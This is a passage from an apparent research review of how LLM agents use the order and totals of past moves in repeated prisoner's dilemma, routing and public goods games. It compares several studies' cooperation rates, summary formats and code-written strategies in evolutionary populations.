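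Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the effect of long histories worse. In their most striking example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in the Trust Game 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 6.9 per cent with it. But they chose the game with the largest difference for each model, and some results show the opposite. Gemma-3-12B contributed nothing in the public goods game at almost every history length without reasoning, but with reasoning it contributed more than half the time when it could see two or more rounds.

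Several models that skipped the reasoning also cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma when they were given no history. They can't have been reciprocating, because they had no record of the other player's moves. Their steady cooperation with longer histories may also have been unconditional.

### Transcripts and totals

A researcher could test whether a model needs the order of moves by giving it a full transcript in some games and only the totals in others. The closest experiment in the prisoner's dilemma is in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They had copies of four models play each other for ten rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, 30 times per condition. They presented the history as a table or as sentences, with or without a summary of each player's cooperation rate, the payoffs so far, and how often each outcome had occurred.

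Adding the summary changed cooperation by this many percentage points:

| Model | Added to a table | Added to sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10.7 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

Only the two small changes for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. By comparison, rewriting the description of the player's role as a bulleted list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent.

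The models always received the summary in addition to the transcript, so they could always see the order of moves. They could also have worked out the totals themselves, since they had only ten rounds to read. And when two players cooperate nearly all the time, as GPT-5.2 did with the role description used in these games, the order of their moves carries little information.

Ye and colleagues also tested the models against four fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat (TFT) and ALLD, which produce more varied histories. In these games, adding the summary to the sentences changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by an average of 11 points per opponent, counting increases and decreases alike. For the other three models, the average was below 4 points. So at least one model may treat totals differently when it doesn't have to add them up itself.

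*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the format of the history low priority in checks on whether cooperation is stable, on the grounds that it affects "only how history is recalled". That is true when the same transcript is laid out differently. But replacing the transcript with totals would remove the order of the moves, and a model that relied on that order would have to play differently.

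Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, replaced the transcript with a summary, but in a routing game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Players repeatedly chose routes through a road network, where each route becomes slower as more players use it. Some players saw the whole conversation so far, including their own earlier answers, while others saw a cumulative summary of past results. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium with the summary.

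This doesn't settle the question for the prisoner's dilemma. The summary was usually a table of earlier rounds, so it could still show their order, and it also removed the players' earlier reasoning. Play closer to equilibrium also doesn't mean more cooperation. The network is a standard example of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road can slow everyone's journey when each player takes the route that is best for them.

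### Strategies written as code

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies in words. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. ChatGPT-4o then turned the descriptions into Python programs, which are easier to examine than a model that chooses one move at a time.

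The programs used history in several ways:

- Many looked for repeating patterns up to a fixed length, which requires the order of moves.
- Most cooperative and neutral programs opened with cooperation and then broadly followed TFT, which looks back one round.
- Some of Claude's aggressive programs tried cooperating after several consecutive rounds of mutual defection. They had to know that the defections came in a row.
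- Claude's programs often compared the two players' total payoffs.

Comparing total payoffs amounts to comparing how often each player defected. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player gains 5 points on the other each time it defects alone, and the gap doesn't change when both make the same move. The gap is therefore always five times the difference between the two players' total defections. CURE tracks this same difference, which doesn't depend on the order of moves.

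Models may use history better when they write code to play the game than when they choose each move directly. Willis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that chose moves one at a time failed to detect that an opponent was copying them.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, each of which also wrote the code for its own strategies. The table shows what happened when aggressive and cooperative programs by the same model met in 1,000-round matches without errors:

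| Model | Aggressive programs cooperated | Cooperative programs cooperated | Aggressive payoff | Cooperative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 26% | 37% | 2.09 | 1.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 29.8% | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 8.8% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 63.0% | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Every group of aggressive programs averaged less than the 3 points a round that full cooperation brings. The newer models' cooperative programs gave back almost exactly as much cooperation as they received, and neither side came out ahead. They were therefore close to unexploitable in both senses, at least on average against these opponents. The averages don't show how the programs did this, because copying the opponent's last move and keeping a running balance both lead the two sides to cooperate equally often.

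Both studies then put the programs into populations of 12. In each match, a player used a random program of its own type. Types with higher payoffs were more likely to spread, and this continued until only one type remained. The table gives the percentage of populations that became entirely aggressive with the simplest prompt. "Errors" means each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Model | A third aggressive at the start | The same, with errors | Two-thirds aggressive at the start | The same, with errors |
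|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

If all the programs had earned the same, these figures would be about 33 per cent in the first two columns and 67 per cent in the last two. Without errors, aggressive programs did much worse than that in nearly every case. With errors and an aggressive majority, the newer models' cooperative and neutral programs lost most of their advantage. Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises how often the cooperative type beat the neutral one, but the two types behaved so similarly that chance probably decided many of those contests.

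Errors lower the programs' scores because many of them resemble TFT. Two TFT players who make mistakes average 2.25 points a round with these payoffs. Under the simplest prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs averaged 2.62 against each other with errors, so they must have been more forgiving than TFT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged only 2.07. Even if they used running totals, they didn't recover from errors as CURE does.

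Neither study reports how many programs match patterns, count moves or look back only one round. Willis and colleagues published their programs, so anyone could run each one on two histories with the same rounds in a different order and see whether its next move changes.
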